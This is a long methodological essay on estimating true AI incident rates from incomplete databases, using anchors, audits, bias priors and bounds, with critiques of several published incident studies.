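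For recent years, incomplete registers can set limits on the true rate. The recorded rate is the minimum, apart from chance error. If UN experts judge that a register contains at least 80% of deaths, the maximum is the recorded rate divided by 0.8, so a recorded rate of 20 means a true rate between 20 and 25. A mandatory reporting scheme for AI incidents could work the same way. If inspectors were confident that it received reports of at least half of all serious incidents, 200 reported incidents would mean a true number between 200 and 400. This range requires no assumption about where within it the true number falls.

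To test the model, Alkema and New removed all data collected from 2006 onwards and checked whether the resulting 90% intervals contained the estimates based on the full data. For mortality in 2000, the full-data estimates fell outside the intervals in about 9% of the high-mortality countries, close to the expected 10%. But the full-data estimates use the same assumptions about survey bias, so this test could not detect an error common to all surveys.

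### Election results and the errors pollsters share

Election results give pollsters a nearly perfect anchor. Each polling company's methods tend to favour one party by a certain amount. Pollsters call this amount a *house effect*, and it corresponds to a bias term.

Jackman's *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* combined 66 polls, with more than 72,000 interviews, that five organisations conducted before Australia's 2004 election. In a version written before the vote, Jackman had to assume that the pollsters were right on average. When he later calibrated the polls against the election result, the data did not support that assumption. An internet poll and Roy Morgan's mostly face-to-face polls had large biases, while the three telephone pollsters were fairly accurate.

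A single election result reveals only the error shared by that election's polls, so estimating how large such errors tend to be requires many elections. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 US state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The typical error of a single poll was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what most published margins of error imply. Polls for the same election also tended to share an error, which averaged about 2 points. One likely reason is that pollsters struggle to reach the same groups and use similar rules to guess who will vote.

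This is the spread of the common bias, the one quantity that counts from several sources can never supply. If shared errors follow a normal distribution, an average size of 2 points means a standard deviation of 2.5. Even a thousand polls before the next election would then leave a 95% interval of about 5 points either way. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that polls favoured neither party across the whole period, so past elections indicate the size of the next shared error but not its direction.

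Shared errors can be larger than the American average. *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition* (2016) reports that Spanish pollsters collectively misjudged the gap between the two main parties by 7 points. Panagopoulos (2021) found that most final national polls in the 2020 US election overestimated support for Joe Biden.

The method could still carry over to AI incidents, even though no event like an election reveals their true rate. If researchers obtained anchors for ten kinds of AI harm, they could calculate the bias the databases share for each kind and see how much it varies. That would give them a defensible prior for the bias in an eleventh kind.

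### Random samples: COVID-19 infections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, official figures missed most infections because tests were scarce and many infected people had no symptoms. Irons and Raftery estimated the true number of infections in every US state using random surveys from only two, Indiana and Ohio (*Estimating SARS-CoV-2 infections from deaths, confirmed cases, tests, and random surveys*, 2021).

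The Indiana survey, described in a preprint by Irons and Raftery, took place in late April 2020. Of about 3,600 people tested for the virus, 1.74% were infected at the time, and 1.09% of a similar number had antibodies from an earlier infection. These results showed roughly how many people had been infected by then. Comparing this with the number of deaths gave the share of infections that were fatal, 0.84% in Indiana. Researchers could then use deaths, which follow infection by about 23 days on average, to estimate infections throughout the year.

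Irons and Raftery then extended their estimates to states without a survey, using each state's own deaths and tests and a relationship found in Indiana and Ohio. In both of those states, the share of infections that testing had confirmed grew roughly with the square root of the number of tests per person, so four times as many tests doubled the share. The slopes were similar in the two states.

They estimated that the virus had infected 65 million people, or 19.7% of the US population, by 7 March 2021, and that about 60% of these infections had gone unreported. Their figures imply that 20% of New York City residents had been infected as of June 2020, which matches a separate study of blood samples from hospital patients.

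However, the choice of anchor mattered a great deal. A random survey in Connecticut found antibodies in 4.0% of people in the summer of 2020, while the model estimated 8.9%. Irons and Raftery had left this survey out because only 7.8% of those invited took part. They also dropped the later survey rounds in Indiana, which had response rates below 8%. But the surveys they kept had response rates of only 23.4% and 18.5%, so those results could be substantially biased too. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a different method and estimated 83 million infections through December 2020, while Irons and Raftery estimated 50 million.

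Indiana also shows how quickly an anchor can go out of date. By 1 May 2020 there had been 14.7 infections for every confirmed case. By March 2021 the ratio for the whole pandemic had fallen to 2.3. Someone still multiplying confirmed cases by 14.7 would have estimated almost ten million infections in a state of fewer than seven million people.

### Which anchors could AI incidents have?

Mandatory crash reports come closest to a complete register. Manufacturers have difficulty hiding a serious crash because it usually involves the police, an insurer or a hospital, and because fully automated cars record their own driving. The reports could therefore be used to check what share of serious robotaxi crashes a news-based database contains. They are less useful for driver assistance in private cars, since some manufacturers learn of far fewer crashes than others.

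Company usage data could provide exposure and, if the company runs a classifier over its conversations, an estimate of the true rate. But classifiers are misleading when incidents are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations contain an incident. A classifier that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations will flag about 1,090, of which about 1,000 are false alarms. Counting every flag as an incident would overstate the rate about elevenfold.

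Auditors can correct this by checking random samples of logs by hand. Checking every conversation the classifier flagged and a random sample of the rest is more efficient than sampling from all conversations, because 10,000 conversations drawn from the whole set would contain only one incident on average. In the example, the auditors would confirm 90 incidents among the flagged conversations. If they then read 10,000 unflagged conversations and found no incidents, the 95% upper limit for that group would be about 3 in 10,000, or 300 incidents across all unflagged conversations. Their estimate of the total would range from 90 to about 390. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged conversations, so further checking should focus on them.

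The auditors also need to choose the sample themselves. If a company selects the logs, the audit has the same problem as voluntary disclosure. Logs show only what happened in the conversation, so they can reveal that a chatbot encouraged self-harm, but usually not whether the person was injured. When open-weight models run on private computers, there may be no company with logs to audit.

Victim surveys can detect harm that leaves no trace in company records, such as fraud with a cloned voice. If 100 out of 10,000 randomly chosen people report such a fraud, the 95% interval for the rate is about 0.8% to 1.2%. Surveys fail for rare harms. If only one person in 10,000 is a victim and 0.5% of the others answer yes by mistake, the survey will record about 50 false victims for each real one. Surveys also fail when people cannot recognise the harm, as with a biased credit score.

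In their study of college assaults, Bradshaw and Blei used a national victim survey to set a prior centred on 4.1 assaults per 1,000 people a year and a reporting rate of 22%. From this prior and the colleges' counts, they estimated that the reporting rate rose from 17.3% in 2014 to 24.2% in 2018. But the survey's figures for people aged 18 to 20 ranged from 1.2 to 10.1 per 1,000 over the same years, and the government marks the lowest figure as imprecise. Some victims may also hide an assault from an interviewer. When Bradshaw and Blei allowed for this, their estimates of overall incidence and reporting changed more than their comparisons between kinds of college.

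### What an audit can tell us about a database

Suppose auditors examine a random sample of logs and find 400 incidents. They look up each one in a database and find 20. The estimated capture probability is 5%, and the 95% interval for a share of 20 out of 400 runs from about 3.3% to 7.6%. If the database has 1,000 entries for the same kind of harm and the same period, the number of incidents that occurred is

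$$\frac{1{,}000}{0.05} = 20{,}000, \qquad\text{with an interval from}\qquad \frac{1{,}000}{0.076}\approx 13{,}000 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{1{,}000}{0.033}\approx 31{,}000.$$

The calculation is the same as in capture–recapture, with the audit as the second list, but random selection makes the two lists independent, so we don't have to assume independence. If the auditors had collected their 400 incidents from court cases, which journalists follow, those incidents might be four times as likely to be in the database as incidents in general. The capture probability for all incidents would then be 1.25%, and the true number 80,000.

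The precision depends more on the 20 matches than on the 400 incidents. The relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of matches, or 22%. If the capture probability were 0.1%, an audit of the same size would probably find no matches. That result would imply that the capture probability is below about 0.75% and that at least 130,000 incidents occurred, but it would not give an upper limit on the number of incidents.

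Auditors who know what fraction of all use they sampled can estimate the total without the database. If the 400 incidents came from a random 2% of the logs, the direct estimate is also 20,000, with a much narrower interval of about 18,000 to 22,000. Linking the audit to the database is still worthwhile because the database includes months, companies and countries that the audit did not cover. With the capture probability, the auditors can use the database's counts to estimate totals there.

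### When can an anchor for one year or harm serve for another?

An anchor can be carried over safely only if the capture probability is the same in both places, or if the modeller knows how it differs. Over time, the uncertainty grows with coverage drift. If the log of the capture probability takes an independent step each year with a standard deviation of $\omega$, and the audit's own error on the log scale is $\sigma_a$, the total error after $k$ years is

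$$\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + k\,\omega^2}.$$

The table applies this to the audit above, assuming the database again has 1,000 entries and its capture typically drifts by about 35% a year ($\omega = 0.3$).

| Years since the audit | 95% interval for the true number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13,000 to 31,000 |
| 1 | 9,700 to 41,000 |
| 4 | 5,700 to 70,000 |

After four years, most of the uncertainty comes from drift, so a small new audit would help a lot, whereas making the original audit larger would hardly help. The formula also assumes that drift is equally likely to go in either direction. In Indiana, reporting improved month after month as testing expanded, and an estimate that ignored this would have been far outside such an interval.

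Using an anchor from one harm to estimate another is riskier. In the invented example of the six filters, a database captured 81% of fatal robotaxi crashes but 0.4% of AI errors in medical records. Applying the crash figure to the 40 entries about medical records would give an estimate of 49 errors, when 10,000 had occurred. Adding a general allowance for differences between harms would make the interval too wide to be useful. Sharing an anchor is more reasonable between harms that pass the same filters in much the same way, such as voice-cloning fraud against private individuals and against small businesses, though a modeller should still widen the interval.

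Irons and Raftery had a better basis for extending their anchor, because they had measured a cause of the change (the number of tests) and could compare its effect in two states. For an AI incident database, staff hours or the number of articles that editors reviewed might serve the same purpose as the number of tests. Researchers would need at least two audits, at different levels of staffing, to estimate how strongly capture depends on staffing, and a third to check whether the relationship holds.

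## How have attempts on AI incident data fared?

No research preprint seems to model AI incidents with a separate bias term for each source. Sidhu and colleagues describe incident analysis in AI safety as a young field that has mostly looked for causes and general patterns. But several groups have worked on parts of the problem, and one could check its results against a nearly complete record.

The nearest Bayesian model comes from Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. OWASP, a software-security organisation, publishes an expert ranking of the main risks in applications built on large language models. Lambros and Wilson compared this ranking with recorded incidents, taking 6,297 entries from three databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from AIAAIC. Three language models sorted the entries into 20 categories,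 and the Bayesian model corrects each category's count for sorting mistakes. It does not correct for under-reporting, so incidents missing from all four databases remain uncounted, even though Lambros and Wilson describe the quantity they estimate as the true underlying rate.

Even the correction for sorting mistakes depends heavily on priors. For 16 of the 20 categories, nobody had measured what share of the relevant AIAAIC entries the software finds, so the model uses a prior that averages about 1%. Its 95% range is 0.025% to 3.6%, so the correction could multiply a count by anything from 28 to 4,000. If the software files ten AIAAIC entries under one category, the average values of the priors imply that five belong there and make up 1% of the total, so there should be 500 such entries. But the data include only 342 AIAAIC entries of all kinds. Lambros and Wilson use the estimates only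 to rank categories, and the estimates get a quarter of the weight in the blended ranking.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes a measure, the *E-value*, of how large a bias would have to be to explain a finding. If recorded harm is twice as common in highly automated systems, the E-value is $2+\sqrt{2}$, or about 3.4. A hidden cause of harm would then have to be linked to both automation and harm by a factor of at least 3.4 to explain the whole difference. This measure makes findings from incident databases look too secure, because the chance that an incident is recorded directly multiplies the count. The finding would disappear if journalists were only twice as likely to report failures of highly automated systems.

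### Self-driving cars: a test against mandatory reports

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, by Sophia Abraham, Taiye Chen and colleagues, provides the most informative test. Their method corrects monthly counts from the AI Incident Database for late reports, exposure and media attention, then assigns each month to one of six phases modelled on epidemics, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The phase depends on how the month's figure compares with the series' average and whether it is rising.

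Abraham and colleagues tried this on 75 incidents involving self-driving cars. California requires companies that test such cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year, so the state's records are close to a complete count. The researchers compared the incidents with these records over what they count as 85 months, although the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

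The two series had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly. Reporting delays do not explain the mismatch. Shifting the series against each other by up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. *Cohen's kappa* expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

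$$\kappa = \frac{0.153-0.097}{1-0.097} = 0.062.$$

A value of 1 would be perfect agreement, so the phases from the database said almost nothing about the phases in the state's records.

A constant bias term could not repair this, because it multiplies every month's count by the same number. That would leave the correlation at 0.123 and every peak in the same month. To match the state's records, the bias would have to change from month to month, and without those records nobody would know how much to change it.

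The robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the state's records fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. Over the following six months, self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database rose slightly, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of media coverage. If so, the capture probability went up just as Cruise's collisions nearly stopped. However, the rise was only about two incidents, well within chance, so the case illustrates how coverage can mislead but isn't strong evidence that it did.

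Small monthly counts also limit the correlation in the main result. The state's records contain 793 collision reports, or about nine a month over 85 months, while the database listed fewer than one self-driving incident a month. Even if every collision had the same small probability of appearing in the database, random variation would have limited the expected correlation to between about 0.3 and 0.5, assuming the state's monthly counts had a standard deviation of four to six (they ranged from 0 to 22). The observed correlation of 0.123 is still lower than that, but the shortfall is much smaller than a comparison with 1 suggests.

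The comparison of phases was similarly limited. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which counts as a separate phase, while the state recorded at least one collision every month. The phases could therefore match in at most 39 months. They matched in 13, compared with about eight expected by chance.

The database also includes incidents outside California, near misses, and a complaint that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. None of these would appear in the state's collision reports, so some of the mismatch would remain even if the database's coverage never changed.

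Exposure figures did not settle the trend either. Companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California between December 2020 and November 2024, and the database listed 39 incidents over the same period, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly rate fell, but the decline could have been due to chance, and the incidents were drawn from a wider area than the mileage. A straight line fitted to all the monthly counts since 2014 was flat, while a negative binomial model fitted to the same counts showed a 44% increase roughly every three years.

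Abraham and colleagues conclude that corrections of this kind cannot replace experts who read the reports. To show what experts could do, they picked out three turning points from the database's entries: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. The choices are sensible, but the researchers had already analysed the state's records, so the exercise doesn't show what a panel would have found without those records.

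### Deepfakes: what robustness checks can show

For deepfakes, no authority keeps a record like California's. Abraham and colleagues applied their method to 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. To measure exposure, they used GitHub, a website where programmers share code and mark projects they like with a star. They added up the stars of eight deepfake tools and let each star lose half its weight every 24 months. Google searches for "deepfake" measured attention. Their model of the expected count $\mu_t$ is

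$$\log\mu_t = \log(\text{exposure}_t) + a + b_1t + b_2t^2 + b_3\,(\text{searches}_t).$$

They then treat the difference between the logs of the observed and expected counts as the risk that exposure and attention do not explain. But the equation also contains time and time squared, so this measure of risk can show departures from a smooth trend but not the trend itself. If the harm done per tool had grown smoothly tenfold, the two time terms would absorb most of the growth and the measure would hardly move.

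The adjustment for attention is very uncertain too. An increase of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the 95% interval runs from 15% fewer to about four times as many. Stars are a weak measure of exposure because they reflect programmers' interest in a tool rather than how many deepfakes people make with it. Abraham and colleagues also rescaled the star index to run from 10 to 100, so exposure in their model could grow at most tenfold, however fast the tools spread.

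After these adjustments, an algorithm that looks for lasting changes in the average found a jump in risk in March 2022. Risk then stayed above its earlier level for the remaining 43 months. Abraham and colleagues call this change irreversible and report that the result held in every check, including different half-lives for the stars and different settings of the algorithm.

The date of the jump and the number of periods varied between analyses. When the researchers repeated the analysis, the jump moved to February 2022 with half-lives of 6 and 12 months, and to September 2021 with 24 months, the value used in the main analysis. A more sensitive setting of the algorithm divided the series into five periods instead of three. In the last of these, from February 2025, risk was back near its long-run average, even though the database was then listing 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than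 ever before. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had fallen or the number of stars had grown faster than the number of incidents.

More fundamentally, every check used the same incident counts. Such checks can show that a result doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice, but they can't detect an error in the counts themselves. If journalists began to cover a much larger share of deepfakes in early 2022, for reasons that searches for the word "deepfake" don't reflect, the jump would appear under every half-life and every setting, even with no change in harm. In the self-driving case, the main conclusions also stayed the same when Abraham and colleagues varied the settings, yet the phases bore almost no relation to the state's records.

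The sparse early data make some of the finer conclusions doubtful as well. Abraham and colleagues compared the three months before and after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, and report that the change significantly reduced deepfake risk. The database was then gaining 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so those six months would have contained about two.

### Chatbots and self-harm: an estimate that hardly uses the databases

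Mengesha and colleagues used incident databases only to set a minimum when they estimated self-harm conversations in the United States. They built the harm and exposure figures from other sources. They estimated that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while exposure tripled.

Mengesha and colleagues based the exposure figure on the number of people who use ChatGPT each week. They scaled this number up to all chatbots using OpenAI's share of web traffic, and down to the United States using the share of ChatGPT's users who live there. This gave about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then multiplied by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of its weekly users who have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

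To get from exposure to harm, they multiplied the conversations by the share of responses that OpenAI itself had judged undesirable. They put this share at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. If the number of users grew steadily during 2025, about 44% of that year's conversations took place in the first period, 20% in the second and 36% in the third. The average for the year is then

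$$0.44\times 60\% + 0.20\times 20\% + 0.36\times 8\% \approx 33\%.$$

The fall in harm per conversation from 60% to 33% is therefore OpenAI's reported improvement averaged over the year, calculated without any incident counts. OpenAI measured the percentages on what it called challenging conversations, so the 60% may be too high for ordinary ones. It also published some of the results only as graphs or relative changes, and published none for models before GPT-4o.

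Other chatbots may not have improved, and OpenAI's share of users was around 60% by the end of 2025. If every other chatbot had stayed at 60% harmful responses all year, the overall share of harmful responses for 2025 would have been about 44% instead of 33%, and harmful conversations would have reached 5.3 million. The share would still have fallen under this fairly pessimistic assumption, but that result depends on OpenAI's grading of its own models.

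The databases would have given a very different impression. Matching entries rose from two to twelve in the AI Incident Database and from eight to 77 in the OECD's monitor, before duplicates and stories about general patterns were removed. Even the highest minimum from the AI Incident Database, about 110,000 cases of harm in 2025, is so far below 4 million that it barely affects the result. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that incident data will usually have little influence at current levels of reporting.

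### Where the 58.6% comes from

Mengesha and colleagues give 58.6% of the weight to "mitigating" (use rises while harm per use falls), 9.8% to "escalating" (both rise) and 31.6% to "unclassifiable". These figures follow from their own assumptions that each harm estimate was probably right to within a factor of two, and each exposure estimate to within a factor of 1.5.

With these inputs, there is about an 82% chance that harm per conversation fell, a 14% chance that it rose and a 4% chance that it hardly changed. To penalize doubt about the direction, Mengesha and colleagues then subtract the 14% from the 82%, divide the remainder of nearly 69% between mitigating and escalating, and count everything else as unclassifiable. The 58.6% figure is therefore considerably lower than the probability, on their own assumptions, that chatbots became safer per conversation.

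The next table repeats the calculation with other uncertainties. The last row accounts for the harm figure having been calculated from the exposure figure. If the exposure figure is 30% too high, the harm figure is too, and the error cancels out of the ratio. The published calculation draws the two errors independently and so counts the uncertainty about exposure twice.

| Uncertainty of each harm estimate | Mitigating | Escalating | Unclassifiable |
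|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2, as published | 58.6% | 9.8% | 31.6% |
| Factor of 1.5 | 79% | 5% | 16% |
| Factor of 3 | 39% | 12% | 49% |
| Factor of 2, with errors in exposure carried over to harm | 80% | 5% | 15% |

Mengesha and colleagues give no way to derive these factors from data, so the weights reflect their judgement of their sources' quality. None of the rows accounts for possible errors in OpenAI's percentages that would favour its newer models.

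Their estimate is better supported for self-driving cars, where they used the national regulator's mandatory crash reports. These recorded 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles, and mitigating received 91% of the weight. The 2025 mileage is less certain because they extrapolated it from Waymo's published totals, assuming that Waymo drives about 58% of all autonomous miles. Their two sources for that share gave 49% and 68%. Using either one alone would put the 2025 rate between roughly 4.4 and 7.5, still below the 2024 rate.

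Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify three other questions, on AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors, and investment scams that use deepfakes. The data on scams, for example, are incomplete. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but only the later report gives the number that mentioned AI (about 4,400), and older surveys suggest that fewer than one fraud victim in twenty complains to the authorities or a consumer body. Nobody knows how many people the scammers approached. Of the five questions, they could answer only the two that had harm figures from outside the news and a usable measure of exposure.

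### The insurers' index

Trout and colleagues combined more kinds of source than anyone else, seeking an equivalent of road deaths per mile for frontier AI. Their incident index is the average of four series, each divided by its 2023 value where that value was available. They did not use a statistical model, but they discuss the biases of each series in words.

| Series | How its coverage may change, according to Trout and colleagues |
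|---|---|
| Entries about generative and frontier AI in the AI Incident Database | Rises with public attention, falls as AI failures become routine |
| OpenAI's moderation actions, notices from users, and reports of child abuse material | Rises as the company invests in detection; includes duplicates and harm it prevented |
| Anthropic's banned accounts and reports of child abuse material | Rises as the company invests in detection; includes harm it prevented |
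| Lawsuits over generative and frontier AI | Depends on the legal market as well as on harm |

A second index measures use by averaging user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on access to models, which counts double. By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19.3 times. Incidents per unit of use had therefore fallen to 19.6% of their 2023 level.

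To test this, Trout and colleagues left out each series in turn and then every pair within an index. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. In the exception, the incident index contained only the two companies' disclosures and stood at 146 times its starting level. The researchers attribute this partly to missing data, since several of the company series have no figures for 2023. That explanation is reasonable, but the decline still depends on having the database or the lawsuits in the index.

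The ratio still includes any change in capture, so the next table divides it by several assumed changes. Using a single figure for four such different series is a simplification, but it shows how much the result depends on the assumed change in capture.

| Change in capture, 2023 to 2025 | True incidents per unit of use in 2025, relative to 2023 |
|---|---|
| Doubled | 10% |
| Stayed the same | 20% |
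| Halved | 39% |
| Fell to a fifth | 98% |
| Fell to a tenth | 196% |

Trout and colleagues argue that company figures overstate incidents because they include harm that the companies prevented, and that the true decline is therefore steeper than the measured one. But they divided each series by its own starting value, so a constant overstatement cancels. Their argument holds only if the overstatement grew after 2023, as it might have if detection improved.

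They suspect the opposite drift, towards underreporting, in the AI Incident Database. If they are right, part of the measured decline comes from failures that no longer make the news. Leaving out one or two series does not settle this, because drift that affects most of the series would remain in nearly every version. The counts do show relative drift. Lawsuits roughly tripled while database entries roughly doubled, so at least one of the two did not follow the true number of incidents.

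They cautiously conclude that there is good evidence that use is growing much faster than recorded incidents, which is consistent with each use becoming safer. They add that three yearly figures cannot establish a statistical trend and that the index combines harm, attempted misuse and legal claims.

If safety per use stayed the same, the AI Incident Database's coverage must have fallen about fivefold in two years. The self-harm estimates offer a rough check, and they show coverage rising between 1.8-fold and 3.6-fold in a single year. This is weak evidence about the database as a whole, because it concerns only one kind of harm, and lawsuits over teenage suicides were drawing unusual attention to that harm at the time. But it shows that coverage can change by factors of this size within a year, and that Trout and colleagues' assumption of falling coverage does not hold for every kind of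 harm.

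## How should the remaining uncertainty be checked and reported?

Most checks in the studies of AI incidents reused the same counts as the estimates, so they could not have shown that the estimated level was wrong. An analyst can do better with a few extra steps, most of which need no new data.

### Fix the event and the exposure

Mengesha and colleagues ask every question in the same form: among these subjects, exposed in this way, how many harmful events occur per period? For coding agents (AI systems that write and run software), the question could be: among sessions in which an agent could change a user's files, how many per year ended with the agent deleting files the user wanted to keep? The sessions are the exposure and the deletions are the events.

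The analyst also has to decide whether deleting twenty files in one session is one incident, and whether a file restored from a backup counts. It is best to write down both decisions before looking at any counts, because someone who has seen the results could choose a definition that favours a particular result. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a question may be too narrow if a search finds many entries that match part of it but few that match all of it.

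They then grade the evidence for harm and for exposure separately. Direct measurement ranks highest, followed by combinations of partial sources, then expert judgement. The answer gets the lower of the two grades.

In an invented example for the coding agents, database A lists 600 deletions in one year and 1,200 in the next, while database B lists 150 and 300. Sessions grew from 40 million to 100 million. The analyst believes that A captures between 2% and 20% of deletions, and uses a normal prior on the logarithm of A's capture rate that puts 95% of the probability in this range. The prior's median is a capture rate of 6.3%. B's capture rate must be a quarter of A's, because B lists a quarter as many deletions. For the second year, the model estimates 19,000 deletions, with a 95% interval from 6,000 to 60,000.

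### Simulate data with a known bias

To test the model, the analyst picks a true number of deletions and a capture probability for each database, simulates the counts and fits the model to them. Suppose there are 40,000 deletions, of which A captures 3% and B 0.75%. The simulated counts will scatter around 1,200 and 300. The model recovers the fourfold ratio between the databases but estimates only 19,000 deletions.

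If the analyst sets the truth at 8,000 and raises both capture probabilities fivefold, the simulated counts look the same and the model again estimates 19,000. The interval contains the truth in both cases. With a truth of 120,000 and a capture probability of 1%, the interval misses the truth in almost every simulation. These simulations can't make the estimate more accurate, but they show how wrong the prior can be before the interval fails, which here is a factor of about three in either direction.

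A standard automated test, *simulation-based calibration checking*, draws each true value from the prior instead. It then counts how many random draws from the posterior fall below the true value, which gives that value's rank. If the program works, every rank is equally common over many repetitions. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) point out in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that earlier versions could not detect a program that ignored the data and returned its prior, because a true value drawn from the prior is equally likely to take any rank among other draws from the prior. They solve this by also ranking quantities that depend on the data, such as the likelihood.

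This test is good at finding programming errors. It can't show that the prior on capture is wrong, because it draws the true values from that same prior. Modrák and colleagues also warn that it can't reveal a mismatch between the model and the process that produced the real data. The analyst should therefore also simulate data from fixed true values far from the prior's centre.

### Compare each prior with its posterior

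A parameter whose posterior repeats its prior has not been learned from the data. The next table gives standard deviations on the log scale.

| Quantity | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of A's count to B's | 1.4 | 0.06 |
| A's capture probability | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Number of deletions | Very wide | 0.59 |

The data determined only the ratio. The estimate of deletions became much more precise as well, but only because its spread now came from the prior on capture. A posterior can also move away from its prior because two priors conflict, so the analyst needs another test.

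### Vary the prior on the common bias

A further test is to change the prior and see which results change. Changing the common bias multiplies both databases' capture rates by the same factor.

| Prior on A's capture | Estimated deletions (95% interval) | A's count relative to B's |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 3.2% | 38,000 (12,000 to 120,000) | 4 |
| Centred on 6.3% | 19,000 (6,000 to 60,000) | 4 |
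| Centred on 12.6% | 9,500 (3,000 to 30,000) | 4 |
| Centred on 6.3%, twice the spread | 19,000 (about 1,900 to 190,000) | 4 |

Halving the assumed capture doubles the estimated total, so the level comes entirely from the prior. The ratio does not move at all.

To decide how wide the prior should be, an analyst can follow Greenland's recommendation and translate it into the data that would carry the same information. An audit with $k$ matches has an error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$ on the log scale, so a prior with a spread of 0.59 carries as much information as an audit with about three matches, and a prior with a spread of 0.2 carries as much as one with 25. An analyst who has seen no audit would struggle to justify the narrower prior.

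### Hold back an anchor and predict it

Suppose auditors have found 400 deletions in a random sample of company logs. Before anyone checks how many of these appear in A, the analyst uses the model to predict the number. A capture rate between 2% and 20% implies roughly 8 to 80 matches. If the auditors find 30, the result is consistent with the prior, though this is a fairly weak test. If they find two, A captures about 0.5% of deletions and the true total is around 240,000, four times the upper end of the interval.

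The test works only if the audit played no part in setting the prior. Afterwards, the analyst can put the audit back into the model. With several audits, the analyst can repeat the test, leaving out each one in turn. Holding back ordinary database entries cannot replace this test, because a model can predict next month's entries well even when its estimate of the true incident rate is wrong by a factor of ten.

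### Why the usual checks miss a wrong level

Stoner and colleagues ran the usual checks on their tuberculosis model. They approximated the posterior with four *chains*, separate runs of a random search through the possible parameter values, each 800,000 steps long. The chains agreed closely, which suggests that they had converged on the same posterior. The team then ran a *posterior predictive check*, which compares data generated from the fitted model with the real data. The model's 95% intervals contained about 99.6% of the recorded counts.

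Both checks are worth making. If the chains disagree, the computation has failed, and a poor match with the recorded counts can reveal too little scatter or a missing trend. But neither check can reveal a wrong level, because different levels predict the same recorded counts. Stoner and colleagues caution that a different prior on reporting would probably have changed their corrected counts.

### Bounds instead of a distribution

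The economist Charles Manski developed an alternative to the single posterior. To calculate *Manski bounds*, an analyst makes only assumptions that are weak enough to defend, then reports every answer they allow without calling any of them more likely. If A lists 1,200 real deletions and captures between 2% and 20% of them, the true number $N$ satisfies

$$\frac{1{,}200}{0.20} = 6{,}000 \;\le\; N \;\le\; \frac{1{,}200}{0.02} = 60{,}000.$$

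The Bayesian interval had the same endpoints as the bounds, but it left a 5% chance that the true value was outside them and treated 19,000 as the middle of the range. The bounds exclude every value outside them and give no reason to favor any value inside.

Manski and Molinari (2020) applied this method to Illinois in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. By 6 April 2020, the state had tested about 0.5% of its population, so without further assumptions almost any share of residents could have been infected. They assumed that untested people were no more likely to have been infected than tested people, since tests went mainly to those with symptoms or known contacts. They also assumed that positive results were correct and that 10% to 40% of people who tested negative had been infected. Under these assumptions, between 0.1% and 51.7% of residents had been infected.

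The lower bound depends on little more than the confirmed cases, but the upper bound depends on people who were never tested. The resulting range is wide, but it can still rule out some estimates. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died, while the bounds implied a death rate of at most 8.6% among all infected people.

Stronger assumptions give narrower bounds. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) could rule out a fatality rate as low as that of flu by assuming only the direction in which testing was selective. When it also limited how selective testing could be, the bounds became much narrower but less credible. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* proposes Manski bounds to account for underreporting in the AI Incident Database, but does not calculate any.

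### Bounds on a trend

A's count doubled from 600 to 1,200. If all we know is that capture was between 2% and 20% in each year, capture could have risen or fallen by as much as tenfold, and the true number of incidents could have changed by a factor of anywhere from 0.2 to 20. A separate assumption about how much capture changed is much more useful than a range for each year.

Analysts often assume that nothing relevant changed. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, consider such assumptions often suspect and discuss *bounded variation* as a weaker alternative, which limits how much could have changed. If capture changed by a factor between 0.7 and 1.5, true growth was between

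$$\frac{2}{1.5} = 1.33 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2}{0.7} = 2.86 \text{ times}.$$

The number of deletions therefore rose, although we don't know by how much. This conclusion would fail only if capture had at least doubled, and an analyst should report that threshold alongside the bounds. A doubling is plausible, since capture in the self-harm estimates appeared to rise between 1.8-fold and 3.6-fold in one year. A limit of 1.5 would have been wrong for that topic.

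The change in risk per session is less clear. Sessions grew 2.5-fold, so deletions per session may have fallen by as much as 47% or risen by as much as 14%.

### A stated prior or bounds?

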